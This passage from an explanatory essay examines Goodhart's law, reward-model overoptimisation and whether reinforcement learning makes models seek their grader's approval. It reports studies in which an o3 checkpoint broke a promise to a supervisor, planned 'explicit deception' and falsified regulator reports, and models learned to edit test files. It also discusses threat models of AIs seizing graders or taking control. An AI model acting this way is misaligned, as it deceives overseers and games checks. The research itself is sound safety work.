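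Tyre offered a counterexample from his own life. At 20 he decided to maximise the number of pages he read each day, and he predictably drifted towards lighter, faster books. This happened because page count was an imperfect measure of what he cared about, not because light books were a strange edge case he had never met before.

Suppose that in an hour a reader can finish 20 pages of a dense book, each worth 3 to him, or 60 pages of a light one, each worth 0.5. Choosing the light book triples the page count but halves the value, from 60 to 30. The page count is therefore more than "a little off" for light books, so the example doesn't contradict Wentworth's bound. But Tyre is right that the failure happened among familiar options, because only how often the reader chose them changed. Someone who tests a measure on the usual mixture of books will therefore find that it works, but will learn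 little about what happens when people start using it to choose books.

Wentworth also mentioned a loophole: an approximation can be badly wrong about terrible options without affecting the choice, as long as it still scores them low, because a search for high scores won't pick them. Errors among the highest-scoring options do matter, and ordinary training data contain few of those options.

### Goodness plus error

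Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments on the dialogue that even unlimited selection on a flawed measure can produce unlimited goodness. He writes the proxy $U$ as a sum

$$U = V + X$$

where $V$ is goodness and $X$ is the error. Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For an option with score $u$, the probability density of its goodness $v$ is proportional to

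$$e^{-v^2/2}\, e^{-(u-v)^2/2} \;=\; e^{-u^2/4}\, e^{-(v-u/2)^2}$$

which is symmetrical around $u/2$. An option that scores 4 therefore has an expected goodness of 2, and the other 2 points are error. Only about one option in 430 scores 4 or more. Goodness lags behind the score, but it keeps rising for as long as the score does.

The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. City sizes and financial losses behave roughly like this. The last row below uses Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed and has a variance of 3.

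| Error | Expected goodness at $U=4$ | At $U=10$ | At $U=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| Normal, variance 3 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| Heavy-tailed, variance 3 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The two errors with variance 3 leave almost the same average goodness among options that score 4, but at a score of 20 the heavy-tailed error leaves only 1/25 as much as the other. Goodness reaches 10 in about one of every $10^{23}$ options, while the heavy-tailed error reaches 10 in about one of every thousand. With the heavy-tailed error, an option that scores 10 therefore nearly always has ordinary goodness and a very large error.

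Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Both require $V$ and $X$ to be independent and $V$ to have a finite average. If $X$ is heavy-tailed and reasonably well behaved, and large values of $V$ are sufficiently rarer than large values of $X$, then the expected goodness of options scoring above a threshold falls back to the average over all options as the threshold rises. If instead the tail of $X$ shrinks faster than any exponential and $V$ has no upper limit, expected goodness grows without limit, even if the errors are usually much larger than the differences in goodness.

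A developer might avoid heavy tails by capping the score, as the 0-to-1 ratings in the software example do. Kwa and colleagues point out that a cap can itself misrepresent what matters. A trading program whose reward has a ceiling and a floor may be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### Errors that depend on goodness

A commenter on the dialogue objected to treating the proxy as goodness plus independent error. The commenter argued that you can always subtract goodness from a proxy and call the remainder "error", but that doesn't make the remainder independent of goodness. On this view, the proxy is a separate function that happens to correlate with goodness in familiar cases and is basically unrelated to it elsewhere.

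Kwa agreed that independence was probably the biggest weakness of the work and "an extremely strong assumption". But he defended the sum, because the error has a natural meaning if it consists of things the proxy counts that aren't part of goodness, such as ways to trick an overseer, or of things that matter but never came up in training. He also doubted that the match in familiar cases was a coincidence, since training fits the proxy to real features of the data. He hoped to replace independence with something weaker, such as errors that average zero at every level of goodness.

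That replacement fails. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, goodness is standard normal, options with goodness between −1 and 1 have normal errors with variance 4, and all other options have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero everywhere. But a score of 10 now comes almost always from a middling option with a large error, because an option that is truly worth 10 is so much rarer. (They give 0 as the limit of expected goodness. A direct calculation gives 1, the top of the range where errors occur. Either way it stops growing.)

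Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped independence in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If goodness and error are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, and goodness varies more than the error, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U>m] \;\sim\; \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m$$

as the threshold $m$ rises, so goodness still grows without limit. The correlation between score and goodness among the selected options falls towards zero at the same time. A developer who watched only that correlation would conclude that the proxy had failed while it was still working.

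The result is much worse in their second case, where goodness follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and heavy-tailed errors are largest where goodness is smallest. As the score rises, expected goodness falls towards zero, its lowest possible value. With one choice of constants, average goodness is about 0.14 among options that score above 10 and about 0.0025 among those that score above 20. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the strong form of the law, in which optimising the measure further does harm. They distinguish it from a weak form, in which optimising further is merely useless.

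Such a dependence could arise because the software agent has limited time for each task, and the more time it spends polishing the report, the less it has for the repair. The best-looking reports could then come with the worst repairs. Nobody has measured how common this pattern is among the outputs that real raters score highest, so it is hard to apply any of these theorems with confidence.

### The rise and fall in experiments

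In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI made an early measurement of overoptimisation in a language model, in the summary-writing experiment that Simplicia cited. The reward model's score kept rising even after people began to like the summaries less. The most heavily optimised summaries were full of triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

Human judgements are expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. Its choices trained smaller proxy reward models, and the researchers then optimised against the proxies and recorded the gold score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

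$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4 and is back to its starting value at about 55.

Training directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality, as measured by GPT-4's preferences, rose and fell in a similar way. A quadratic in $d$ fitted those results about as well as the formula did, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for its exact shape.

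Light-tailed errors that are independent of goodness shouldn't make goodness rise and then fall under optimisation. Neither should errors that are jointly normal with goodness, because goodness then changes in a straight line. Kwa and colleagues therefore examined the tails of the scores from two open reward models. The scores of ordinary model-written text looked roughly normal, though random text gave one ambiguous result. A search for extreme cases found text that scored 2.24 against an average of 0.33, but the starting model would almost never write it. A policy that used this text 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average score, at a KL divergence of 13 from the starting model. Their best guess is that the gold score declines because the errors depend on goodness, though they say a better search might find heavy tails.

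More data delays the decline. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters for *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, and trained proxies on anything from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

Once $K$ is well above $\ln M$, further optimisation brings no more real improvement and risks a decline. The ceiling on improvement grows as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, so raising it by about 40% means squaring the number of comparisons, $M$. For the smallest proxy, the data could not distinguish this growth from growth as $\ln M$. The pattern held even when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

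All these curves measure the gap between a reward model and the judge whose choices trained it. Lambert and Calandra (2023) report in *The Alignment Ceiling* that reward models usually agree with only 60–75% of the human preferences held back for testing. But the gap that matters for item 20 is between the judge and goodness, and more comparisons don't narrow it. In these experiments that gap is zero by definition, because the gold model counts as correct. The experiments therefore give good evidence that optimisation finds a proxy's errors, but no evidence about how large the raters' own errors become at the top of the scale.

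### What a limit on distance guarantees

Developers usually respond by using the KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting model. If goodness is normally distributed under the starting model, with standard deviation $\sigma$, then the average goodness of a policy at KL divergence $K$ must be within $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ of the starting average. So the penalty limits how far the average can rise or fall, as long as the distribution of goodness has no heavy tail of great benefits or great harms.

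Staying close to the starting model doesn't guarantee that a higher score means more goodness. Kwa and colleagues proved that with a heavy-tailed score, a policy can reach any average score while staying as close as one likes to the starting model. The policy does this by making huge errors slightly more common. In the table, the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^3$ in the starting model, and the new policy raises it to $1/t$.

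| Error larger than | Chance at the start | Chance afterwards | Gain in average score | KL divergence | $\chi^2$ divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | at least 1 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | at least 1 | 0.002 | 10,000 |

The more extreme the error, the less KL divergence a model needs to get the same gain from it. A small divergence can also make rare harms much more common. A KL divergence of 0.013 is enough to raise the rate of disastrous answers from one in a billion to one in a thousand.

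The last column is a different measure of distance, which punishes such changes severely. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) recommend it in *Correlated Proxies*. They define a reasonable proxy as one whose correlation with true reward, $r$, is positive for the behaviour of some starting policy. In units of standard deviations, they proved that

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

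With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 1 and a $\chi^2$ divergence of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires a divergence of 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the true reward may not improve. A developer can compute this bound without knowing the true reward, but must assume a value for $r$.

This divergence covers the situations a policy ends up in as well as its actions, which matters for agents. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could stay close to the starting one at every step, giving slightly less insulin each time, and still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. On a scale where higher is better, the starting policy scored −72.6 for the patient's health, and a policy trained on the proxy without a penalty scored −599. A KL penalty on actions brought the score back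 to −73.4, no better than the starting policy. A $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions together reached −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. For single chatbot answers, penalising actions alone is equivalent to penalising situations and actions together, and the ordinary KL penalty did nearly as well as $\chi^2$. Results from chatbots may therefore be a poor guide to how well the KL penalty will work for agents that take hundreds of steps.

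Another option is to limit the search itself. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a fixed proxy that judges only outcomes. The paper assumes that maximising an arbitrary objective would be far worse than acting at random, which would be true if most ways of rearranging the world left people with nothing they value. Under that assumption, it shows that a capable enough agent causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. With the same proxy, a much less capable agent is safe, and one with the right intermediate ability produces valuable results, much like the peak of Gao's curve. The catastrophe result may not apply in practice, because a proxy built on a pretrained model might contain a great deal of information about what people want, and developers may keep correcting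 the proxy instead of leaving it fixed.

### Learning from imperfect checkers

Tasks with a checkable answer allow a cleaner test, because researchers can add errors to the grader used in training and measure the result with a correct one. The grader is a program that marks each attempt as right or wrong, for instance by running tests on code, and it may pass some wrong attempts and fail some right ones.

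Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found a threshold at which such learning reverses. Let $J$ be the share of right attempts that the checker passes minus the share of wrong attempts that it passes. The training method they analyse makes several attempts at a task, compares each score with the group's average, and makes the above-average attempts more likely. Right attempts then beat wrong ones by $J/\sigma$ on average, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores, and the share $p$ of wrong attempts changes at the rate

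$$\dot p = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

with $\eta$ setting the speed. A checker that passes 60% of right attempts and 40% of wrong ones has $J = 0.2$, and wrong attempts slowly die out. If the two figures are the other way round, wrong attempts take over. At $J=0$ there is no drift either way. Rad and colleagues trained a small language model to write Python under artificial noise, and its accuracy on new problems rose or fell as the sign of $J$ predicted.

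On the favourable side of the threshold, their theory predicts that noise affects how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results consistent with this, but *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that tolerance varies a lot. The model Qwen tolerated up to 70% corrupted labels in mathematics and science, but did worse at 50% on graph problems, as did Llama. Tolerance may be high partly because a wrong label does harm only if the model sometimes gives that exact wrong answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls such labels active, and calls the rest, which only waste data, inactive.

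A single figure for $J$ can hide a systematic error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) defines an error as systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as a keyword, and points out that a policy can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones. For example, a checker might pass 90% of right answers, every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase, and 10% of other wrong answers. If 1% of wrong answers contain the phrase at first, $J$ is high, at 0.79. But wrong answers with the phrase pass more often than right answers do, so training favours them. Once all wrong answers contain the phrase, $J$ is −0.1.

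*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested systematic errors in a checker. When the checker always passed wrong answers that contained "python", learning collapsed. When it passed them 80% of the time, learning was much slower, but one model began to recover after about 100 steps and ended somewhat below its normal level. At 50%, the model didn't exploit the error and learned almost normally. Triggers other than "python" never caused a collapse and only left the model stuck at a mediocre level. So a systematic error doesn't always make learning collapse. Much depends on whether exploiting the error earns as much reward as doing the task and whether it is easier.

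In the software example, a false report gets a higher rating than an honest one on failed repairs that nobody can check, so the ratings reward the wrong behaviour on those tasks, however good they are on the others. A policy that can recognise those tasks should learn to give false reports on them and do good work on the rest. Whether it also acquires a general aim of pleasing its grader is a separate question.

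### What would settle it

The missing measurement is how good the raters' favourite outputs are, as judged by someone who doesn't share the raters' blind spots. Developers could take thousands of answers to each task from a starting model, rank them by approval, and pay for a careful check of samples from every level, with most of the checks at the top. For software, the check would include running the repaired programs for a few weeks. If goodness still rises among the highest-rated 0.1%, approval is still a useful guide under that much selection. If goodness levels off or falls, developers should stop optimising at the point where that begins. They would need to plot each kind of task separately, because the false reports would hardly show in an overall average.

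A test that picks the best of 8,192 answers reaches a KL divergence of only about 8 from the starting model, and training can go further. The test also doesn't cover actions that the starting model can't take but a more capable successor could. Rare failures are hard to rule out, too. Even if three million answers were checked and none was disastrous, that would show only, with 95% confidence, that the policy that wrote them produces disasters less than once per million answers.

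## Whether training turns a model towards its grader

A model can learn to falsely report success on repairs nobody can check without acquiring any wider aim. Wentworth's third step is the stronger claim that training replaces "do the task well" with "do what the grader rewards", because the second rule earns a little more reward wherever the grader is wrong. How much that small advantage matters depends on how fast it grows and on what else could earn the same reward.

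### How fast a small advantage grows

In the software example, an agent that does what its rater will like gains an average of 0.03 per task, all from failed repairs that nobody can check.

Suppose the agent acts on this tendency in a share $p$ of its attempts, and otherwise just tries to do the work and report it truthfully. In a very simple model of selection, the log-odds of the tendency grow at a rate equal to its net advantage:

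$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.03 - c$$

Here $c$ is the reward the tendency loses per task, for example because the agent puts effort into the rater that it could have put into the code. The unit of time depends on the size of the training steps. A tendency that starts at 1% has log-odds of about −4.6, so if $c$ is 0, it reaches 50% after 4.6/0.03 ≈ 153 units. If $c$ is 0.02, it needs about 460 units. If $c$ is above 0.03, the tendency shrinks, however long training lasts.

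The formula lets a rare tendency grow as easily as a common one, which is generous, since training can reinforce only what the model actually does. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from a group that studies how a model's starting point shapes its later training, uses an update proportional to an option's advantage multiplied by its probability. With two options and no cost, that gives

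$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 2\,p(1-p)\times 0.03$$

Rad and colleagues' equation for imperfect checkers has the same shape.

| Starting share | Time to reach 50%, first formula | Time to reach 50%, second formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73 | 221 |
| 1% | 153 | 1,800 |
| 0.1% | 230 | 16,900 |

The units in the two columns aren't strictly comparable, but the proportional increases in time are. Lowering the tendency's starting rate from 1% to 0.1% makes the time 1.5 times as long in the first model and more than nine times as long in the second. A model that seldom thinks about its rater when training begins may therefore finish training before the advantage has much effect.

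Both calculations keep the ratings fixed, leave out penalties for lies that the rater catches, and assume that the agent gets no better at either approach. They also assume that only two tendencies compete, which is probably the least realistic simplification. A third tendency is the narrow habit of claiming success whenever nobody can check. It earns the same 0.03 without any model of the rater, and it probably uses fewer resources. So the raters' mistake pushes the agent away from honesty, but no more strongly towards a general interest in ratings than towards this habit.

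### Motives that earn the same score

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, use their "behavioural selection model" to handle ties like this. The model treats a motive as a pattern that helps to predict what an AI will do, whether or not anything inside the AI resembles a wish. A motive gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces leads training to reinforce that motive. When several motives do equally well, the outcome depends on other factors, such as how simply the network can represent each one.

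Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motive that would all score about as well as possible. A fitness-seeker wants training to select it, or wants something that leads almost directly to that, such as reward. A schemer wants something it could bring about after being selected, so it earns reward in order to be selected. A kludge is a collection of narrower motives that happen to add up to high-scoring behaviour. The habit of claiming success on unchecked repairs would be part of a kludge.

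Turner allows that varied training keeps reinforcing a goal that applies to every task, and the argument for fitness-seekers rests on this point. A schemer's goal also applies to every task, but a schemer needs some extra reasoning, roughly "seek reward only as long as this serves my real goal". Training never exercises the case where reward stops serving that goal, so the extra reasoning may weaken or never form. Cotra's account, in which an AI with some unrelated goal plays along during training, needs this extra step, but Wentworth's doesn't. Redwood Research argues only that fitness-seekers are plausible, and calls it far from certain that they will arise.

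### Why varied training might favour the grader

In *Physics of RL* (2026), Alexander Meinke of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research turns the point about goals that apply everywhere into a mathematical model. He divides an AI model's attempts at each task into two kinds: those where it reasons about what the grader wants and acts on that, and those where it uses skills specific to the task. The kind that scores better becomes more common, and each kind improves with use.

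On a single task, training can favour reasoning about the grader over task-specific skill in two ways. Reasoning about the grader may score higher from the start (a skill gap) and stay ahead because the task-specific skill improves too slowly. Or it may start level or behind but improve fast enough to overtake. If neither happens, the model learns good habits for the task and no particular tendency to reason about the grader. Meinke notes that a model could in principle get a perfect score by memorising the right action for every training situation, without representing reward at all.

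Adding more tasks matters because of transfer, meaning that practice on one task strengthens a tendency or skill on another. As a simplified example, suppose the software agent reasons about its grader in 1% of attempts, with an advantage of 0.03, while also learning the narrow habit, which shrinks that advantage by 1% per unit of time. The log-odds of reasoning about the grader can then rise by at most 0.03/0.01, or 3, so the tendency stalls at about 17%. Suppose the agent also trains on ten other tasks, each with the same initial advantage, and each strengthens the tendency a tenth as much as the original task does. If the narrow habits don't carry over between tasks, the total rise doubles to 6 and the tendency reaches about 80%. If they carry over as well as the tendency does, the agent also learns them twice as fast, and the tendency still stalls at about 17%.

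Reward-seeking did better in Meinke's fuller simulations, in which tasks differed in difficulty and similarity. It increased with the variety of tasks as long as it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the direct skills. Meinke also found that reward-seeking could come to dominate even from a rarer starting tendency if training was varied enough. When he plotted the variety needed against the starting tendency on logarithmic scales, the result was a nearly straight line.

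He calls several of his assumptions strong and unrealistic. For instance, he assumes that getting better at doing the task directly doesn't help the model reason about the grader, and that transfer from different tasks simply adds up. A commenter pointed out that his analysis leaves out the resources each approach uses, and that including them could change the result in either direction. If reasoning about the grader replaces many separate skills, it uses few resources and should win from almost any starting point. If it works only on top of those skills, because knowing what the grader wants doesn't tell you how to fix a bug, it uses additional resources. Another commenter thought that motives tied to a particular context might often make the best strategies easier to notice and learn.

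Meinke's comparison of a general motive with local skills also leaves out "do what the user actually wants", another general motive and one that matters a great deal for Tyre's hope. It applies to mazes and sonnets as readily as "do what the grader rewards", so varied training should help both motives against narrow habits. Which gains more would then depend on how often graders reward something users don't want, and on how common each motive was at the start.

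On 3 December 2026, van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework meant to replace some of this guesswork with measurement. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers report that it held up across several training pipelines and models. Such measurements could test whether varied training favours reward-seeking, as Meinke's model predicts.

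### How much the starting point decides

Tyre hoped that an AI would come to care about people before it understood its raters, and that this head start would last. In Geodesic's model, a head start grows when two options earn the same reward, because the option that starts out more common gets larger updates.

Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 20% of attempts because it wants to help, succeeds in another 10% because it wants a high score, and fails in the remaining 70%. Suppose also that it always succeeds when it acts on either motive. Geodesic's equations then imply that by the time the model succeeds in 99% of attempts, the wish to help drives about 92.5% of attempts and the wish for a high score about 6.5%, so the ratio between them has grown from two to one to about fourteen to one. If the starting shares were swapped, the final shares would be too. The success rate follows the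 same curve during training in both cases, so developers couldn't use it to tell which motive had become dominant.

Geodesic also considers a case where rewards differ. A model can solve 80% of its tasks honestly, for an average reward of 0.8, but could get 1 every time by exploiting the grader. If both approaches start out equally common, training leads the model to exploit the grader. If the exploit starts out rare, the model learns to work honestly first, then drifts to the exploit if training continues for long enough. In this analysis, training always ends up favouring the option with the highest reward. An early good motive is therefore safe only where it gets as much reward as its rivals. Where raters reward a mistake, it only delays the shift to a rival, though the delay might outlast a real, finite training run. Chance also matters, because training uses a limited number of attempts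 at each step. In simulations with few attempts and large steps, some runs found the exploit early and kept using it, even from starting points that had looked safe.

All this depends on the formula used for the policy. Under the first formula in this section, two motives with equal rewards would keep their two-to-one ratio forever. Geodesic presents the models as aids to intuition, not as proof that language models behave this way.

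Some experiments show similar patterns. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), Barzdukas and colleagues taught language models to respond sometimes as one persona, Alice, and sometimes as another, Bob. When they then used reinforcement learning to reward answers on Bob's set of questions, the model responded as Bob nearly all the time. Its accuracy on Alice's set fell to 0%, even though the two sets contained the same underlying questions. The model still had the knowledge, but training had selected a persona that didn't use it on Alice's set. Because the researchers deliberately built in the two personas, the experiment shows that training can select between motive-like patterns, but not how often ordinary models contain two such distinct patterns.

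Brown and Young (2026) ran a closer test of Tyre's idea in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small agents to walk through mazes to an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then retrained most of them on a second object. Afterwards they put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent went to. The agents still favoured features of the first object, even when the second object had none of them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, and learned to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of training could change which object an agent preferred.

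So early goals can persist and can crowd out later ones. But the first object didn't appear in the second round of training in these experiments, so an agent lost no reward by still preferring it, as in the earlier case of equal rewards. Tyre needs an early goal that survives even when acting on it reduces reward, as it does whenever the honest report is the unpopular one. The agents were also more inclined to remember shape than colour, so what persists may not be the part of the lesson the trainer had in mind.

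What happens before reinforcement learning mostly determines a language model's starting point. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that developers should therefore pay attention to the motives a model acts on while it explores, because reinforcement learning can reward or penalize only those motives.

### Planting opposite beliefs about the grader

These models don't show how much a real system cares about its grader, and neither does good behaviour alone. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this by changing what a model believed about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed to match.

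The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, began with matters of taste in Python code, such as whether to build a list with a compact expression (a comprehension) or a written-out loop. They generated thousands of fake memos, articles and training manuals describing a world in which the automatic grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. They trained one copy of a model on these documents. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. Then both copies wrote code. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, define the result as

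$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $f$ is a feature such as comprehensions, $G_f$ means that the grader prefers it, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the other party prefers the opposite. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour.

In early trials the researchers planted only one preference at a time, and models seemed to infer that whatever one authority liked, the others would like too. A model that switched to comprehensions might therefore have been trying to please the user. Giving the user the opposite preference rules out that explanation. The researchers planted the beliefs through training instead of only stating them in the prompt, because a capable model may take a stray remark about graders as a sign that it is being tested.

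They first checked the method on known cases by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other tests, the version trained to please the user leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this happened because that version learned its role poorly and the original model already leaned that way. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means a small gap in the grader's favour isn't reliable evidence that training has turned a model towards its grader.

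The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved stages, of OpenAI's o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. Across 14 coding tests, the gap between the grader and each of the other parties grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gaps among users, leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little, so the later models hadn't simply become more responsive to everything in the documents. The growth in the grader's gap was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

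A preference for quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment to test honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership demanded finishing the task by any means. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its work.

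| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke the promise before it had seen any documents, so the documents hardly taught it to lie. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour, whereas learning that the company's leadership demanded honesty made little difference. In one transcript, which the researchers chose because it was vivid, the model recalled the leadership's view, reasoned that the tests would fail if it kept its word, and described its plan as "explicit deception". A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern, with a small gap early in training and a large one late.

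For the last check, Redwood Research supplied two models that it had trained on coding tasks with a grader that was easy to cheat. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. After this training, the average gap in favour of the grader on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The planted documents never mentioned test files, and editing them has no obvious bearing on how a model writes loops. The jump in gpt-oss-120b is therefore good evidence that learning to cheat can spread into a general readiness to please the grader, as Wentworth's third step predicts. It also fits poorly with the early form of Turner's account of reward, in which a trained system has no special reason to think about reward at all. Kimi's small change is a reason not to expect the same effect in every model, although the documents described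 OpenAI's graders and leadership, and Kimi, a Chinese model, may not have connected them with itself.

The o3 evidence comes from one run of one family of models, on mostly short, simple tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so they show the effect of reinforcement learning for capabilities alone, not how the finished product behaved. Training on the documents might also have altered the models in ways nobody checked. And "reward-seeking" here covers both a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake and one that pursues it to protect some other goal. The result partly fits the views of Christiano, Cotra and Wentworth, but doesn't show which of them is right.

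### The attempt to repeat it on Olmo

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a replication posted on 4 December 2026, vigji (2026), a participant in a course on AI safety research, applied Højmark and colleagues' method to Olmo 3. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The shift towards the grader that Højmark and colleagues had seen in o3 didn't appear.

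This could mean that such training doesn't generally produce reward-seeking. Or Olmo's reinforcement learning may have been too short or too uniform, since under Meinke's model less varied training should produce less reward-seeking. Its graders may also have left less to exploit. Olmo had also already been trained on chosen examples and on preferences, and if the starting point matters as much as Geodesic suggests, those stages could have strengthened other motives enough that reinforcement learning never displaced them.

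The failure may equally lie in the measurement. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warned that a null result on a new model might only mean a poor setup. That warning applies here, because this was one person's first attempt, on a different model. They also found that planted beliefs sometimes surfaced when they questioned a model directly but had no effect on its work. It would help to run the recipe on a version of Olmo deliberately trained to please its grader. If the method missed that too, we could conclude little about the original from the null result.

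Olmo does seem to become more alert to testing. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation. The rate was about 1% during pretraining, rose substantially with training on examples, collapsed with training on preferences, and rose again with reinforcement learning. The post cites earlier work in which about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate. If both findings hold, the same kind of training made Olmo more aware of evaluators without making it side with them. This matches Wentworth's distinction between having a concept and planning towards it.

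The Apollo researchers have released their documents, so others can now try. A commenter on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* wondered whether the method works only because no developer has yet trained a model with anything like it, so models haven't learned to distrust what they read in training. The researchers share some of this doubt about more capable models.

### From pleasing the grader to controlling it

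A model that breaks a promise in order to satisfy its grader behaves badly, but it leaves the grader in charge. Wentworth's fourth step is about models seizing their graders or controlling what observers see, and the models in these experiments had no opportunity to do either. Meinke grants that a reward-seeker might behave well outside training if it based its actions there on what a good grader would reward.

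Redwood Research argues that the danger depends heavily on how long the AI thinks an episode lasts, where an episode is a set of actions that share a reward. An AI that gets its score after writing one program can't take over the world before the score arrives, but one that treats a year of work inside a company as a single episode might find that taking control is the best way to get a high score. Wentworth's version of the danger also requires that the AI be able to reach the real raters during the episode. Short episodes make that less likely, though Redwood Research worries that AIs in different episodes might cooperate.

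There are narrower and wider motives that would score just as well in ordinary training. An AI might care only about the reward that follows its current action, which in standard methods is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, at most 1, discounts later rewards. When the only reward comes at the end of a task and there is no discounting, every action has the same return, and such an AI behaves just like one that wants a high score for the whole task. But its individual actions have no loyalty to one another when rewards differ, and nobody takes over the world in a single action, so Redwood Research thinks it may be safer. An influence-seeker is more worrying. It wants to go on shaping what the deployed AI does, and will give up reward now if that helps it stay in use.

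An ordinary reward-seeker also has some convenient properties. It would probably report misbehaviour by a copy of itself if set to monitor one, because it would be rewarded for reporting and not for the copy's success. Developers could also offer it control over its reward inside a sealed environment, tell it truthfully what they were doing, and see whether it set the reward to the maximum. An AI that cares only about its current score has good reason to accept if it believes the offer. An influence-seeker would decline, knowing that developers might withdraw it if it accepted.

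The risk is that developers respond to a positive result by training against the test. This may teach a reward-seeker to disbelieve the next offer, or may favour an influence-seeker that would never have accepted one. A company racing its competitors could then end up with a model that passes the test but still has a version of the problem that is harder to see.

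## What language models trained on approval, or on good conduct, have done

Højmark and colleagues studied o3 checkpoints trained with reinforcement learning for capabilities, with no safety training. Companies usually train the models they release on other signals too, such as people's approval of answers and scores for honesty or caution. There is now evidence of how both kinds of signal affect a model, including one case where a company withdrew a product because an approval signal had helped make it worse.

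### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

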